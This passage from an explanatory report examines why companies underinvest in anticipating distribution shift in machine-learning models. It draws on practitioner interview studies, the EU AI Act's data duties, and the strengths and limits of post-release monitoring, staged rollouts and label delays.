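Nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models. Some participants said it was the job of security staff, while others named web developers or the company's owner. The same could easily happen with distribution shift. A data scientist may assume that the product manager knows who the new customers will be, while the product manager assumes that the model's tests cover them.

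One participant estimated that a proper defence would need "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year. Some defences, like robust training, also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and another participant said a bank would not accept that.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and at companies outside the technology industry. The chief operating officer of a healthcare start-up gave an unusually clear example of both explanations. The start-up believed it was largely protected from blind spots because its training and test images came from the same imaging devices. A test score obtained this way is a fair measure of performance on those devices, but it doesn't measure performance at a clinic that uses a different device, so the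 start-up may have misjudged the risk.

The same interviewee called blind spots "low risk" because the result would be a "$300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure". The patient or an insurer would pay the difference, and Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might not consider the risk low. If an unfamiliar scanner caused 1,000 such errors, patients and insurers would lose about $245,000, and the start-up would lose almost nothing unless clinics noticed and stopped buying its product.

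Several interviewees also relied on users to catch errors, thinking they could safely release a biased model because a person would overrule its mistakes. Hopkins and Booth cite earlier research in which people tended to defer to a model even when they would have done better alone. This safeguard costs the company little because it depends on the user's attention, but a company that overestimates that attention will also underestimate p.

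Users can also do some of the testing. Interviewees found user feedback much cheaper than extensive in-house testing, and it showed which errors mattered to people. But the company loses some of its users' trust when it makes mistakes, so it bears part of the loss. A shop that recommends an ugly shirt can probably learn this way without doing much harm, but the healthcare start-up would be getting feedback from patients who had already had the wrong procedure.

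### One department pays and another benefits

The same problem arises inside companies. Mailach and Siegmund, in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, analysed 73 videos, containing 66 hours of talks and conversations, from an online community of people who put models into production. The videos were recorded between April 2020 and May 2022, and more than half of the speakers were managers or other leaders. The researchers identified 17 "anti-patterns", or recurring bad practices, and traced most of them to how companies organise and manage their work.

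Departments often refuse or ignore requests for their data because extracting it takes time and usually brings them nothing in return. Suppose a sales department would have to spend $3,000 of an engineer's time extracting last month's records, which would save the model team $20,000 by revealing a shift before release. The company would gain $17,000, but the sales manager would see only the $3,000 cost.

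In another case, a developer's model worked well on the training data but went wrong in production. He later learned by chance that he had trained it on only one of the streams that made up the full data. This shift existed before release, and somebody else in the company presumably knew about the other streams.

Speakers suggested showing data owners how other teams use their data, and keeping shared data in a central place with documentation and quality measures. Mailach and Siegmund collected these recommendations from practitioners but did not test them. A simpler remedy in the sales department's case might be to let the model team pay the $3,000 from its own budget.

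Tension between data scientists and executives can make it harder to ask for money. One speaker described executives who saw the data-science team as "a money suck" because it kept asking for more data and put nothing into production. Another said he received hate mail from data scientists whenever he mentioned return on investment. Work to anticipate out-of-distribution data is especially hard to defend in such a company, because its best result is that no failure occurs.

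Speakers therefore recommended that data scientists report their progress in terms of business goals rather than technical measures. An executive who ignores a warning that "the test set may not be representative" might listen to an estimate that wrong predictions in the next campaign could cost $50,000. The estimate will be rough, but a developer can give a range and show which assumptions affect it most.

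Mailach and Siegmund looked for videos that discussed teams, so they were bound to find problems between teams, and they chose not to count how often each problem occurred. Their study shows that leaders recognise these problems too, which partly answers the worry that overworked developers are just blaming their managers.

### Why small companies find it harder

In small companies, the manager may think the work is worthwhile but be unable to pay for it. A pet-care start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study trained its model on videos of dogs. Whenever it added new videos and retrained, performance could drop unpredictably. A richer company might train the model several times on the same data and release the best version, but the start-up could afford to train it only once. It therefore avoided adding more varied data until users' requirements forced it to.

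This was a reasonable way to keep an experimental product stable, but in a finished product it would mean the company put off learning about unfamiliar dogs until a customer already owned one. The start-up also kept old versions of its models and data, which makes it easier to find out what has changed, but it did so only because Google had given it free storage credit. Some interviewees said the shifts caused by COVID-19 had shown why such records matter. Another start-up said it was still "too early" to invest in them.

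Better testing can look like failure to investors. Hopkins and Booth report that teams often use accuracy to satisfy investors and may give varied data a lower priority as a result. In the example with two groups of customers, a founder who improved the test set by making the groups equal would have to explain to investors a ten-point drop in accuracy, even though the model had not changed.

Small companies also have less money to lose. A start-up with assets of $300,000 can't pay for a $500,000 failure. By the manager's calculation, halving a 10% chance of such a failure is worth only $15,000 to its owners, because creditors or users would bear the rest of the loss. But the owners would also lose their future business, which may make them more careful. Hopkins and Booth note that an oversight that wouldn't bring down a large technology company could bring down a small one.

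On balance, small companies seem to do less of this work than large ones. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have more trouble than large technology companies getting support for responsible AI, mainly because they are under pressure to survive and move quickly. Large companies can spread the cost of a test across many products and hire specialists to run it.

### Why available tests go unused

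One way to get organisations to do more of this work is to make it cheaper. In the manager's calculation, a tool that cut the cost from $30,000 to $20,000 would make the work worthwhile, even without a new law or concern for users. Deng and colleagues list reducing the effort as one of four ways to win more support for responsible AI. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants hoped that popular software libraries would include ready-made defences.

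However, people often don't use the tools that already exist. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate products built on large language models. The interviews covered representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a social group or ignores its existence. Researchers have published many datasets and programs for measuring these harms, but no more than two participants used any one of them. Six of the 12 worked for large technology companies, so small budgets can't be the whole explanation.

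Many participants had good reasons for rejecting the available tests. Some tests contained wrong labels or didn't measure what they were supposed to. Others were too general. One participant's team needed tests based on workplace situations and had to write its own. A team that rejects an unsuitable test may be anticipating its users better than one that runs it and reports a good score.

Other reasons were more organisational. Participants lacked time to look for tests that "probably exist", and some made their own instead. Licences ruled out certain datasets, and customer agreements could prevent a company from sending customer data to outside tools. One participant's company wanted a short list of cases that must pass before every release, but the participant didn't know how to turn a large public test into "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything".

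Some participants also gave low priority to measuring harms that they didn't know how to reduce. One explained that "you only have so many hours in a week". In the manager's formula, r is zero for such a harm, so measuring it seems to be worth nothing. This can mislead a team considering distribution shift, because a test can prevent losses even if the team can't improve the model. Developers who can't improve a model for older patients can still keep it out of a hospital with many such patients, or tell the doctors there not to rely on it.

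Harvey and colleagues' findings may overstate how much companies neglect shift. Participants said they had less incentive to measure representational harms than problems with quality of service, and a model that becomes inaccurate for new customers usually has a quality-of-service problem. The researchers also suspect that people who had struggled with the tools were more likely to take part. They had great difficulty finding participants, and emailing 73 people they didn't know led to one interview.

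### Customers who ask for evidence

A customer can make a company bear more of the loss by refusing to buy. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study had taken security courses because big clients wanted proof that his company protected their data. If the company in the manager's example could win a contract worth $40,000 in profit, but the customer will sign only after seeing tests on its own records, the company will do the $30,000 of work whatever it thinks about the risk.

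This works best for large customers who know what to ask. A hospital group could withhold full payment until a software company tests its model on recent local patients. A loan applicant can't ask the bank for similar evidence and often doesn't know the bank uses a model. Customers also tend to ask for what they have already heard of. The clients in Mink and colleagues' study required general security training, but none of the courses participants took for clients or employers covered attacks on models.

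### What EU law will require

The law can protect people who have no such bargaining power. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on companies that supply high-risk AI systems, including most systems used to assess creditworthiness and systems used to select job applicants. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect, as far as that purpose requires, the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

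This is close to a legal duty to anticipate shift, because a company can't choose data to suit a setting without first asking what the setting is like. A lender that trained a model on applicants in one country would have to consider how applicants differ in the next. Article 15 also requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Neither article sets a number for how representative or robust is enough. A shop's model for predicting which customers will leave would also not normally count as high-risk.

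The duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A legal duty to do the work makes refusing it more expensive. In the manager's example, the work cost only $5,000 more than its expected benefit to the company, so a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, worth $10,000 on average, would be enough to justify it. But if an inspector would accept a well-written report that costs $2,000 to produce, the company would save money by paying for the report and skipping the work.

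Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates the committees and documents that a law seems to require without changing what it releases. They cite research that found this pattern in how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, and later in how companies handled privacy. They suspect it has begun in responsible AI too.

A rule that made companies pay for the harm itself would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. If the company had to compensate users for a fifth of their losses, a failure would cost it $600,000 instead of $500,000, and the work would be worth exactly the $30,000 it costs. Any larger share would make the work profitable. Writing a report wouldn't reduce the chance of failure, but it might still reduce the compensation the company owes, because courts sometimes accept formal procedures as evidence that a company took care.

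### Do legal duties raise budgets?

The best available evidence comes from privacy law, and it is mixed. Hopkins and Booth asked their interviewees how the GDPR and similar laws had affected them. A large, publicly listed shopping company had spent more than six months of engineering time complying with them. The interviewee there complained about requests to delete data but said that the compliance work had greatly improved the company's data handling in general. Eight other interviewees reported no substantial effect on their work.

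Company size may partly explain the difference. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often cite the risk of breaking a law to win their managers' support, and that this works particularly well in organisations that already have legal and compliance departments. A start-up with 12 employees has no such departments, so the argument may be less effective there.

In the four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, privacy consistently came first, which Deng and colleagues connect with the influence of privacy law. A few studies in their review examined finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws already forbid discrimination or protect privacy. Organisations in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but even then they rarely assigned people with the right expertise or gave systematic support.

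A legal standard can also be lower than the one customers expect. A real-estate company in Hopkins and Booth's study had models that were not accurate enough for its customers but that it considered good enough for the property reports that regulators required. Privacy rules sometimes make data harder to obtain, which can hinder efforts to anticipate out-of-distribution data.

Neither Hopkins and Booth nor Deng and colleagues compare budgets before and after a law took effect. The six months at the shopping company show that a legal duty can make a firm spend heavily, but not how often this happens or whether a duty about representative data would have the same effect. A company can check fairly easily whether it has deleted a customer's record, but showing that a dataset suits a setting is much harder, so a company may find it easier to complete only the paperwork.

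Companies may also respond to a law before it applies. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write policies and allocate resources. Postponing the EU duties may have weakened that incentive, or given companies time to do the work properly. Researchers could investigate this by recording how many hours lenders spend checking their data against the intended setting before and after December 2027, and doing the same for companies whose models the Act does not treat as high-risk. They would also have to look at what the lenders did in those hours, since some of the time could go into writing reports.

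## Can teams rely on monitoring after release instead?

The manager who refused to pay for six weeks of testing could instead release the model to a few customers, watch what happens and fix whatever goes wrong. In that example, a shift had a 10% chance of costing the company $500,000, an expected loss of $50,000. If the company first releases the model to 5% of its customers and the failure shows up among them, the shift costs about $25,000 and the expected loss falls to $2,500. The expected saving of $47,500 is nearly twice what the testing was worth, and the company doesn't have to predict the shift to get it.

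Many engineers seem to rely on monitoring after release. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* reports interviews with 18 engineers, one of whom said "we don't have a good idea" of how a model will behave "until production". Most of the bugs they described were specific to one product. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from the text given to a language model. At another company, half the values in one input were missing for "a long time". Few people would have listed either as a likely shift. Engineers also found it tedious to anticipate every form of data leakage, in which a model learns from information it won't have in real use.

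The interviewers did not compare the failures of teams that anticipate a lot of out-of-distribution data with those of teams that anticipate little, so the study is good evidence of how engineers work but weaker evidence that their approach is the best one.

### How a cautious release works

Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing new models in stages. One company ran a new model on test machines, then on one group of computers and then another, before releasing it to all users. Even where retraining was automatic, an engineer usually checked the results before a model moved to the next stage. Some teams judged new models by a business result. One company that makes a website builder released a change to everyone only if it led significantly more people to subscribe.

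Teams that monitor a released model can turn its failures into test cases. At one small company, every failed prediction goes into a queue, three people review the queue once a week, and analysts collect similar cases. In the example with two groups of customers, mistakes about group B would fill the queue, and the team would then test the next version of the model on more customers from that group. However, the queue contains only the failures that somebody recognised. The test set also becomes harder over time, so a falling score may not mean that the model has got worse.

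Retraining can be slow, so engineers often fix an urgent problem with a simple rule. One model kept missing the Egyptian president's name because writers spell it in many ways. An engineer added a rule that recognises similar spellings, which took much less work than relabelling the training data. Another team worried that its customer-service chatbot would invent opening hours, so the team blocks any suggested reply that mentions a time. The rule also blocks correct replies, but it works immediately and covers invented times that nobody has seen yet. Such rules accumulate, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove old ones even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

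If a rule isn't enough, the team can replace the model. Five engineers kept an older or simpler version to go back to. Most teams also retrained regularly, some every hour and others every few months. One team retrained daily, partly so that no outdated model would last more than a day. None of the engineers had a scientific method for choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind".

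### Shifts that come after the release

A staged release protects a company well against a shift that already exists at release. In Thailand, the team would have noticed the dark rooms at the first clinic. But if customers change six months later, when everyone is already using the model, the failure affects all of them at once. Suppose that half of the $50,000 expected loss comes from such later shifts. The staged release then saves only $23,750, slightly less than the six weeks of testing.

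Going back to an older model is similarly limited. It helps if the new model is faulty, but if the customers have changed, the older model will be making predictions about the same customers, and it was probably trained on even older data.

The first 5% of customers also have to resemble the rest. A company may start in one city because its staff there can help with problems. If group C, the customers missing from the test set, live mostly in the countryside, the first stage will go smoothly and reveal nothing about them. Choosing customers at random would avoid this, but a random 5% of a shop's customers this spring still can't include people who will first shop there in December.

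### Thirty days of unseen mistakes

The company also has to notice a failure before it can limit the damage, so the damage depends heavily on how long that takes. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions a day about which customers will pay an invoice on time, and the correct answer for each arrives 30 days later. If the share of wrong decisions rises from 5% to 15% one morning, the model will have made 300,000 decisions, including 30,000 extra mistakes, by the time the company has the answers for that day.

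| Delay before correct answers arrive | Decisions made before the first full check | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 420 | About 42 |
| One day | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| One year | 3,650,000 | 365,000 |

Retraining more often doesn't help much, because even a model retrained every morning would learn from customer data at least a month old. If the team needs 50,000 labelled cases from after the change, it has to wait about 35 days for them.

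A staged release reduces the damage if the fault is present from the start. A model given 5% of the decisions makes 15,000 in 30 days, including 1,500 extra mistakes. But each stage has to last at least a month, so four stages take at least four months. A manager who would not wait six weeks for testing is unlikely to wait that long, and may expand the release before the first answers arrive.

Long delays in feedback are a problem for real teams. An engineer at a small finance company said that feedback came at least two weeks late, if it came at all. Another described a two-to-three-year effort to set up a process for labelling live data by hand. A third engineer's company paid freelancers to label about 20 cases a day, or 140 a week. If the error rate rose from 5% to 15%, the expected number of mistakes in a week's sample would rise from seven to 21. The company would probably notice after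 about 7,000 extra mistakes instead of 30,000. This works only if a person can tell the correct answer by looking, so a freelancer could label a photograph of a kitchen but not whether a customer will pay next month.

### How quickly teams find and fix problems

*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. About 77% said they monitored their deployed models. 60% said it took two days or less to find and fix a problem, and most of the others said it took from three days to more than a week.

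Monitoring probably detects distribution shift more slowly than these figures suggest, because they cover every kind of problem after release, including slow responses and overloaded servers, which somebody usually notices within minutes. Three quarters of those who monitored had experienced a problem, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring may have revealed problems that others missed, or people may have started monitoring because they had problems.

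The survey also contains evidence that late labels are not an important problem. When practitioners described the challenges of monitoring, only 8% of the answers concerned the quality or availability of data, including missing labels, compared with 40% for the extra work and cost and 31% for the difficulty of setting up the monitors. But only about 31 people answered this question, so the 8% represents very few people. More than half of all respondents had worked with machine learning for three years or less, and may not yet have been responsible for a model that failed unnoticed for a long time.

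*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* reviewed 94 sources, of which 15 reported late or missing labels and 30 reported gaps in organisation and skills. Late labels are a serious obstacle for some teams and hardly matter for others. An advertising company learns within seconds whether somebody has clicked, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid.

Survey respondents complained about learning new tools, dealing with false alarms, storing large amounts of data and paying for labels, all of which matter for the manager's choice. In the 18 interviews, engineers described shifts of one or two weeks when one person was responsible for any problem with a model. If watching a model takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $120,000 a year, the company spends $30,000 every year, the same amount that the manager refused to spend once on testing.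 Sharing monitors between models reduces the cost per model, but a company with no money for anticipation may not have much for monitoring either.

### What happens after an alert

Many monitors compare recent data with older data and send an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold. If a team monitors 100 columns and each triggers a false alarm on 1% of days, an engineer will receive about one false alarm a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, there will be about 30 false alarms for each true one. One of the 18 engineers, who worked on recommendations, ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Ignoring alerts is sensible on most days, but it may delay the response to a real failure.

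*A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports similar complaints from 13 practitioners. One said "I am going to be mad" if somebody wakes them at midnight about a shift that turns out not to exist. The researchers recruited people who either built monitoring tools or needed them, so such problems may be more common in the sample than at a typical company.

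In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence about what people do next. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online shops, and asked them to go through real incidents step by step. One financial-technology team had reduced its false alarms by reacting only when several measurements changed together, such as the number of blank values in a column and the model's predictions. If two measurements each give a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of each other, both will give one on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But the team will miss any fault that affects only one of them.

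Even a correct alert may not show what went wrong. The same team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting at the point where data entered the system. In another company, a filter had been discarding a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed. Five of the seven groups had no diagram of how data moved through their systems, and had to search for the cause of a problem one step at a time. Something like the causal system maps described earlier might have saved them time.

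Monitoring was difficult partly because teams lacked access to other people's data, which is often a problem before release too. A machine-learning team might see strange predictions but have no measurements from the earlier steps, which belonged to another team or an outside supplier. Monitoring can also create a new access problem when it is sold as an online service, as several companies do. Practitioners told Shergadwala and colleagues that customers often didn't want to send their data to another company's computers.

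If the data are correct, the cause may lie outside the company's systems, such as a holiday that changed sales in one country or a campaign that attracted new customers. Leest and colleagues found that practitioners depended on analysts and domain experts to explain such changes. In five groups, much of the knowledge about what a correct output looks like was not written down, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". A team that did not interview its shop managers before release may therefore have to call them afterwards, when mistakes are already accumulating.

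One advantage of talking to the expert after release is that "Why did predictions for new customers jump on Tuesday?" is much easier to answer than "What might change next year?" The expert can also see that the answer matters. Expert Monitoring is an attempt to have these explanations ready beforehand.

Some outcomes stay hidden no matter how long a team waits, as they did for the phone company that acted on its churn predictions. Two of the focus groups dealt with this by not acting on their predictions for a small share of cases. Two others couldn't do this because of regulation or the risk to the business. A bank, for example, can't easily leave a random sample of suspicious payments unchecked just to learn how many are fraudulent.

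### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team with late labels can use the model's own probabilities to estimate its accuracy straight away. Many models give a probability along with each answer, for example a 95% chance that a customer will pay. If those probabilities are reliable, their average is an estimate of the share of answers that are correct:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to its answer in case i, and n is the number of cases. The probabilities are *calibrated* if answers with a probability of 95% are right 95% of the time, answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and so on. Developers can check this on the test set before release.

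In the example with two groups, suppose the model gives its answers a probability of 95% for group A and 70% for group B. With a 90/10 mix, the average probability is 92.5%. When the mix moves to 50/50, the average falls to 82.5% on the first day, so the company doesn't have to wait 30 days for labels. It also doesn't need to record who belongs to which group, as the reweighting described earlier would require. At 10,000 decisions a day, it could discover 1,000 extra mistakes a day almost as soon as they began.

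The estimate is correct only if the model is still calibrated on the new data. If the relation between input and answer changes in group A, the model may be right about only 80% of those customers while still giving its answers a probability of 95%. The estimate then stays at 82.5% while the true accuracy is 75%, so the company overlooks another 750 mistakes a day. The method can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as the airplane shown to a classifier for cats and dogs.

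This weakness is common in the tools that companies use. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* found many tools and approaches that check for changes in the inputs or predictions, but only two of its 94 sources monitored changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Eight offered a substitute for missing labels, but it is still unclear how far teams can trust such substitutes.

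There is also little evidence about how well monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or an approach, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live use. Many of the untested claims came from the websites of companies that sell the tools. These tools may work well, but managers have little evidence that monitoring is more certain than forecasting.

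The review recommends checking estimates against labels for a sample of cases, including cases that caused no alert. A team that checks only the alerts can count the false ones but can't find the problems its monitor missed.

### Testing a known change in advance

The tests on altered data described earlier, also called counterfactual tests, can help a team decide which alerts matter. Shergadwala and colleagues mention a column of measurements that switches from feet to yards. To simulate this, a developer could take 10,000 old cases with known answers, divide only that column by three and run the model again. If accuracy falls from 92% to 78%, the change would cause 1,400 extra mistakes a day, and an alert about that column should wake somebody up. If deleting all the values in another column lowers accuracy only to 91.8%, that would cause 20 extra mistakes a day, and the alert can wait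 until Monday. A few dozen such tests would give the engineer on duty a much better idea of which alerts to ignore.

The test assumes that the correct answers stay the same. This holds when only the unit changes, because recording a distance in yards doesn't affect how likely a customer is to pay, but not after an event like the competitor's campaign in the earlier example. The test also assumes that the change happens the way the developer imagined. If only half of the suppliers switch to yards, the column will mix units, and the effect may be quite different.

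Engineers can test the monitor in a similar way. The 2026 review suggests that researchers deliberately introduce faults, such as corrupted data or a failed server, and record whether the monitor detects them and identifies the right cause. This would show how well a monitor handles the faults somebody thought to introduce. At three of the companies in the 18 interviews, engineers created artificial data to imitate failures that had already occurred in live use. This makes the test faults more realistic but limits them to kinds of failure the company has already seen.

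### What a monitor has to assume

Somebody has to decide what a monitor will measure and how much change is normal. One practitioner in the study by Shergadwala and colleagues had worked on an app that people used more at weekends. A monitor that compares each day with the day before would send an alert every Saturday. Comparing each Saturday with the previous one would stop these false alarms, but it relies on somebody's prediction that the pattern will repeat every week, which may not hold at Christmas.

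Another engineer noticed that data which should have covered 50 American states covered only 40. A program can easily check this if someone has specified that there should be 50. One focus group expected its model to give a positive answer in about 5% of cases, and would have treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. That expectation is also a forecast, and it could be wrong, since the world might have changed and the model might be right.

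The thresholds are hard to choose for the same reason that shifts are hard to anticipate. An engineer at a cloud-computing company said that "no one knows how to set" the values that trigger an alert. Teams can start from past data, but that assumes future data will vary about as much as past data did. Thresholds based on the online shop's earlier discounts would have triggered an alert as soon as "buy one, get two free" began, but the marketing department already knew about the offer.

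Monitoring requires easier guesses than a full forecast does. To decide to record customers' age, a team only has to think that it might matter. It doesn't have to predict how many young customers will come or how they will behave. The team can also change a bad threshold later, but it can't recover data it never collected. If nobody thought to store which camera took each picture, an engineer who later sees accuracy fall can't tell whether the new cameras are responsible.

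### Where monitoring can replace most anticipation

Monitoring is most useful when mistakes do little harm, somebody can reverse them, and the team sees them quickly. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of system, most of which appeared in earlier examples.

| System | Cost of a mistake | Can somebody reverse it? | When does the team find out? | Is monitoring enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
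| Recommending shirts | A customer ignores the suggestion | Yes | Within hours, from clicks and sales | Usually |
| Predicting which customers will leave | A wasted offer or a lost customer | Partly | Up to a year later | Only with a small trial first |
| Moving money through a chatbot | A customer may miss a rent payment | Often | The same day, if the customer complains | Only with limits on each transfer |
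| Approving loans | An unpaid debt, or a refusal to somebody who would have repaid | Rarely | Years later, or never for people refused | No |
| Screening eyes for disease | A patient may lose their sight | No | Months later, or never | No |

A team that recommends shirts can reasonably skip most of the forecasting, release the model to a few customers, and spend its time on getting feedback quickly and making it easy to restore the old version. It still needs to decide what to measure. Clicks might rise because the model has started recommending strange shirts that people look at but don't buy, so the team should record sales as well.

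Even excellent monitoring of the eye-screening model would find a problem only after some patients had received wrong results, and the discovery would benefit later patients. A team that releases such a model without studying the clinics is using its first patients to find problems that a visit might have revealed, and those patients may not know it. Monitoring is still necessary because no visit will reveal everything, but the team should first look for failures that it couldn't correct afterwards.

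Many systems fall between these extremes, and a team can sometimes redesign one so that monitoring works better. The bank could limit transfers through its chatbot to £100 at first and hold each one for an hour so that customers can cancel it. A mistaken transfer would then be small and easy to reverse, and the bank would learn about it the same day. But to choose the limit and the delay, somebody at the bank has to imagine a customer who asks about moving £500, never reads the confirmation message, and has rent due the next morning.
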